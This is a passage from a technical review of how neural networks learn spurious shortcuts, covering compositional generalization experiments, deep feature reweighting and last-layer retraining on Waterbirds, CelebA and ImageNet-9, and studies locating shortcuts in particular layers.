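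The result depends on a broad definition of equivalence, which required two sequences' outputs to match on at least 1% of inputs. When they had to match on 95%, direct models scored 84% on supposedly new sequences, because many near-duplicates no longer counted as equivalent. A benchmark can therefore greatly overstate recombination if it treats a combination as new whenever that exact sequence is absent from training.

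Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which is how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those at test. If sorting nearly always comes first in training, position and function are spuriously correlated, and a model may learn to sort only in first position. Accuracy fell steadily, including for step-by-step models, as the training and test positions diverged. The experiment therefore tests shortcuts as well as recombination, and shows that supervising the separate steps doesn't remove the shortcut.

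Coverage of pairs mattered less in some settings. With the letter substitutions, large changes to which functions appeared next to each other did little harm, except in the most extreme cases. The evidence comes mostly from small transformers and artificial sequences. Tests on a programming benchmark with Llama 3 8B, a larger pretrained model, confirmed the effect of equivalent sequences but couldn't control coverage.

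Practising each part alone may not make up for combinations missing from training. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to transform strings, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. They distinguish skills, such as a single transformation, from routing, the choice of which earlier result a skill uses. When they withheld a skill or a routing pattern from reinforcement learning, adding isolated examples of it did not repair the gap, but adding combinations that used it did.

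Kong and colleagues explain this much as others explain spurious correlations. If each problem comes with one standard solution, a skill almost always appears in the same context, and a model can fit the examples without learning which part of the solution the skill produced. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations and rewards those that succeed, which can separate the skill from its usual context. This works only if the model sometimes produces the useful variation. In their experiments, models did best on new combinations when the worked examples covered every skill and routing pattern, and reinforcement learning then focused on combinations missing from those examples.

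## Pretrained features reused with a retrained last layer

Ordinary classifiers can produce scores that are close to additive, as compositional risk minimization assumes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) compared a Waterbirds classifier's scores for whole pictures, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of the scores for its two parts.

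This suggests that the network detects the bird and the background almost independently, and that the shortcut comes from how much weight it gives each one. The last layer sets those weights, so replacing it might be enough to remove the shortcut.

### Deep feature reweighting

In most image classifiers, the last layer is a linear classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, keeps the features and replaces this layer:

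1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out images with group labels, take the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
4. Compute the network's features for these images, rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
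5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random samples, and average the weights.

In the earlier bird example, the odds are 19 to 1 for the background and 9 to 1 for the shape, so the best linear classifier gives them weights of ln 19 (2.94) and ln 9 (2.20) and follows the background whenever the two disagree. In a balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so its best weight is ln 1, or zero, while the shape's stays at 2.20. The balance doesn't have to be perfect in this example, because with a 75% match the background's weight is ln 3 (1.10), low enough that the classifier follows the shape when they disagree.

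The L1 penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of those images. The penalty makes the new layer sparse, which removes unnecessary features. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where accuracy rose from about 85% with a single fit to 88.6% with the average of three.

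The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose the strength by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on both halves. The table compares the result with ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy here weights the groups by their share of the training data.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
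|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | validation only | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO but doesn't need group labels for the training images. However, it learns from the validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose its settings. DFR also lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on each dataset, because it stops relying on a cue that is usually right in the training distribution.

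The new layer should be fitted to images that the network hasn't trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. The network had already fitted those images of blond men, so it computed different features for them than for new images of blond men. Leaving all blond men out of the first stage, and using them only to fit the last layer, raised the figure to 89.0%. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, DFR had no such unseen images.

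### Whether ordinary training learns the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ERM often learns the core feature well but gives it too little weight. To test this on Waterbirds, they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained without minority images classified 38.4% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. However, all of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognize birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

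A second set of experiments used networks with random starting weights. Each image combined a simple digit, 0 or 1, with a harder picture that determined the label, as in the work of Shah and colleagues. The harder picture was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the simple digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as accurately as a network trained without the simple digits.

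When the match was 100%, the new layer still did well on digits and clothing but not on vehicles. As a control, described in the paper's appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell 0 from 1, then fitted a new last layer to classify the harder pictures. It scored 92.5% on the other digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. On clothing and vehicles, it did about as well as the network trained on the full images. The high score on clothing is therefore no evidence that that network had learned anything about clothes, because features for telling 0 from 1 work nearly as well.

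So the claim holds for these images as long as some of the training images, even just 1%, are exceptions to the shortcut. This is stronger evidence than finding a subnetwork in a biased network, because a new last layer can only combine existing features, whereas a mask search can build new ones.

Theory does not yet explain this result. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* analyses a two-layer network in which the weights for the core feature hardly move from their starting values, which would leave a new last layer with little to use. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, acknowledge that they have no substantial theoretical justification for assuming that ERM learns both core and spurious features.

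### How much comes from pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied where the features came from. The table gives worst-group accuracy after they fitted a new last layer on balanced validation images.

| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased training set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

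On Waterbirds, most of the success comes from pretraining on ImageNet. Features from a network that had never trained on Waterbirds came within about 4 points of the best result, while features from a network trained only on Waterbirds were barely useful. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is probably too few to learn what birds look like.

CelebA, with more than 160,000 training images, is better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature. When the network was not pretrained, retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. But the core feature, hair colour, is fairly simple, so this doesn't show that ERM would also learn a complex core feature when a simple shortcut is available.

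Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report an even clearer case in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They tested ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. With a new last layer, its features gave 94.0% accuracy on the worst group before being trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features, especially with large-scale pretraining. The same caution applies to many results in the earlier sections, because most networks tested on Waterbirds start from ImageNet weights.

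The same study used DFR to find out what group DRO changes in a network. On Waterbirds, a network trained with ERM classified 68.8% of the worst group correctly, and one trained with group DRO classified 90.6%. After DFR retrained the last layer of both networks, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method that reweights groups or classes beat ERM by more than one or two points after the last layer was retrained. DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks either, except on one satellite image dataset whose test images came from later years than its training images. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by finding good weights for the last layer.

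Weight decay also seems to affect worst-group accuracy through the last layer. On CelebA, the network that Izmailov and colleagues trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but it had the highest after the last layer was retrained. The choice of network mattered more than weight decay. On three of the four image datasets, networks with higher average accuracy after ordinary training also had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, where retraining the last layer often brought no improvement.

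### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds pictures are artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on ImageNet-9. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for the nine classes. When they fitted it on the original photographs, the network scored 92% on objects on a black background and 86% on objects with random backgrounds. Fitting it on pictures with random backgrounds raised both scores. Fitting it on an equal mix of those pictures and the originals also kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

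| Images used to fit the last layer | Prediction unchanged when the background changes | Prediction matches the background's class |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Both | 93.1% | 11.7% |

The paper describes the last column as the share of pictures that the network assigned to the background's class rather than the object's. That can't be quite right for the first row, since the network was wrong on only about 14% of these pictures. The count probably includes the roughly one in nine pictures whose background comes from the object's own class. If so, a network that ignored backgrounds would score around 11%, and the new last layer removed nearly all of the measurable tendency to answer with the background's class.

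Reusing good features is not enough to prevent reliance on spurious correlations if the new last layer is trained on ordinary photographs. The linear classifiers in *LeVLJEPA* were trained this way and still had background gaps of 11 to 12 points.

Retraining the last layer helped much less with another shortcut, which is that networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 based 21.4% of its decisions on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this share to 34.0% by fitting a new last layer on images repainted in other styles to scramble their textures. Training the whole network on those images raises it to 81.4%, so most of the preference for texture seems to lie in the features. Both changes reduce accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3%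 with full training.

### Which layers cause the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They trained two copies of a network side by side on the same task, one on clean data, in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label, and the other on biased data. They divided each copy into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, and built hybrids that took some blocks from one copy and trained the rest on the opposite kind of data.

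These hybrids measure two effects, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting and encoding. If early blocks from the biased network still cause errors when the later blocks train on clean data, those early blocks must have lost information about the core feature (forgetting). If early blocks from the clean network reduce errors when the later blocks train on biased data, the biased network's early blocks must have made the spurious feature easier to use (encoding).

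One experiment fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in over 99% of the biased training images. On clean test images, the network trained on clean images had an error rate of 2.1%, and the one trained on biased images had an error rate of 18.2%. Retraining only the biased network's last layer on clean data removed 67% of the difference, lowering its error rate to about 7.4%. Across four network designs and three datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with a digit as a watermark), retraining the last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the difference.

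Tsoy and Konstantinov's summary is that deep layers mostly forget core features. The classifier itself accounts for by far the largest share of the damage, so the result also supports the view that ERM mostly weights its features badly. But 12% to 33% of the damage was in the features, where a new last layer can't repair it.

The share of the damage that lies in the features also depends on how strong the correlation is. For a small vision transformer, the share was 19% when nearly every image had a misleading watermark and 36% when about one image in 16 was left clean. But the total damage was much smaller in the second case, so the damage in the features fell from about 2.7 points of error to about 1.9.

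Networks encode spurious features earlier, but how early depends on the feature. In the vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the watermark's encoding. On CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in every design, perhaps because a network needs many layers to recognize gender. The paper's summary that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features therefore fits the watermark results better than the CelebA results.

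No single block explained the whole shortcut. One test also shows why the order of training matters. On the watermarked photographs, Tsoy and Konstantinov took the last layer from the clean network and trained all the layers below it on biased data. This removed at most about 4% of the damage, because the lower layers learned to pass the shortcut through the clean layer. DFR avoids this by freezing the features before it fits the last layer.

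Retraining more of the network might repair the damage that remains in the features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by retraining additional layers from scratch on the balanced validation images.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

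A few hundred images are enough to reweight a network's existing features but not to learn new ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that changing the learning rate of particular blocks, or freezing them, could reduce reliance on a shortcut. The best blocks to change varied with the dataset and the network, so they advise against a general rule for choosing them.

### Retraining without group labels

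Building DFR's balanced set requires group labels, and researchers have tried several ways to avoid them. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. If this were generally true, last-layer retraining would not require balanced data.

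Hill and colleagues, including two of that paper's authors, first suspected that the reason was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. The features of held-out images don't collapse in this way, so they might have given the new layer more information about the minority groups. But the researchers found no strong sign of collapse within the usual length of training.

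They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it made the network worse when the held-out set was less balanced. The retrained network's accuracy was close to that of a network trained by ERM at the held-out set's ratio. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, but less consistently on CelebA.

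This explains the earlier gains. On Waterbirds, the 2023 study took its held-out images from the validation set, where birds and backgrounds are balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, it compared retraining with ERM networks trained on extra copies of examples from the rarer class, which lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy on those datasets.

Balancing the classes can still help, because it sometimes brings the groups closer to equal size. In the CelebA training data, making blond and non-blond people equally common raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. But in Waterbirds, 95% of the birds still appear on the matching background after balancing, because that share is the same for both kinds of bird. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, Hill and colleagues found that ERM did better than every version of retraining without group labels.

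Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) instead uses the original network's mistakes. It gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

β · e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label, β corrects for the size of the class, and γ is a constant to tune. If γ is 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Images on which the shortcut fails tend to have a low p, so the weights bring the groups closer to balance without labels. An image with a blurred bird or a wrong label also has a low p, however, and gains weight for the wrong reason.

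Hill and colleagues expect that DFR, which explicitly balances the groups, is probably the upper limit for methods of this kind. Choosing settings such as γ usually requires group labels, as it does for other methods, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to fit the model. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that evaluations of many methods still assume full knowledge of the relevant groups in the validation set.

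Last-layer retraining therefore requires someone to know which correlation is spurious and to supply data in which it is weaker. Several hundred images may be enough, but retraining on them reduces reliance only on the correlations that are weaker in those images. If a designer balances birds and backgrounds but a photographer's signature still appears on every waterbird picture, the new layer will probably rely on the signature. It may do so more than the old layer did, because the background no longer helps predict the label.
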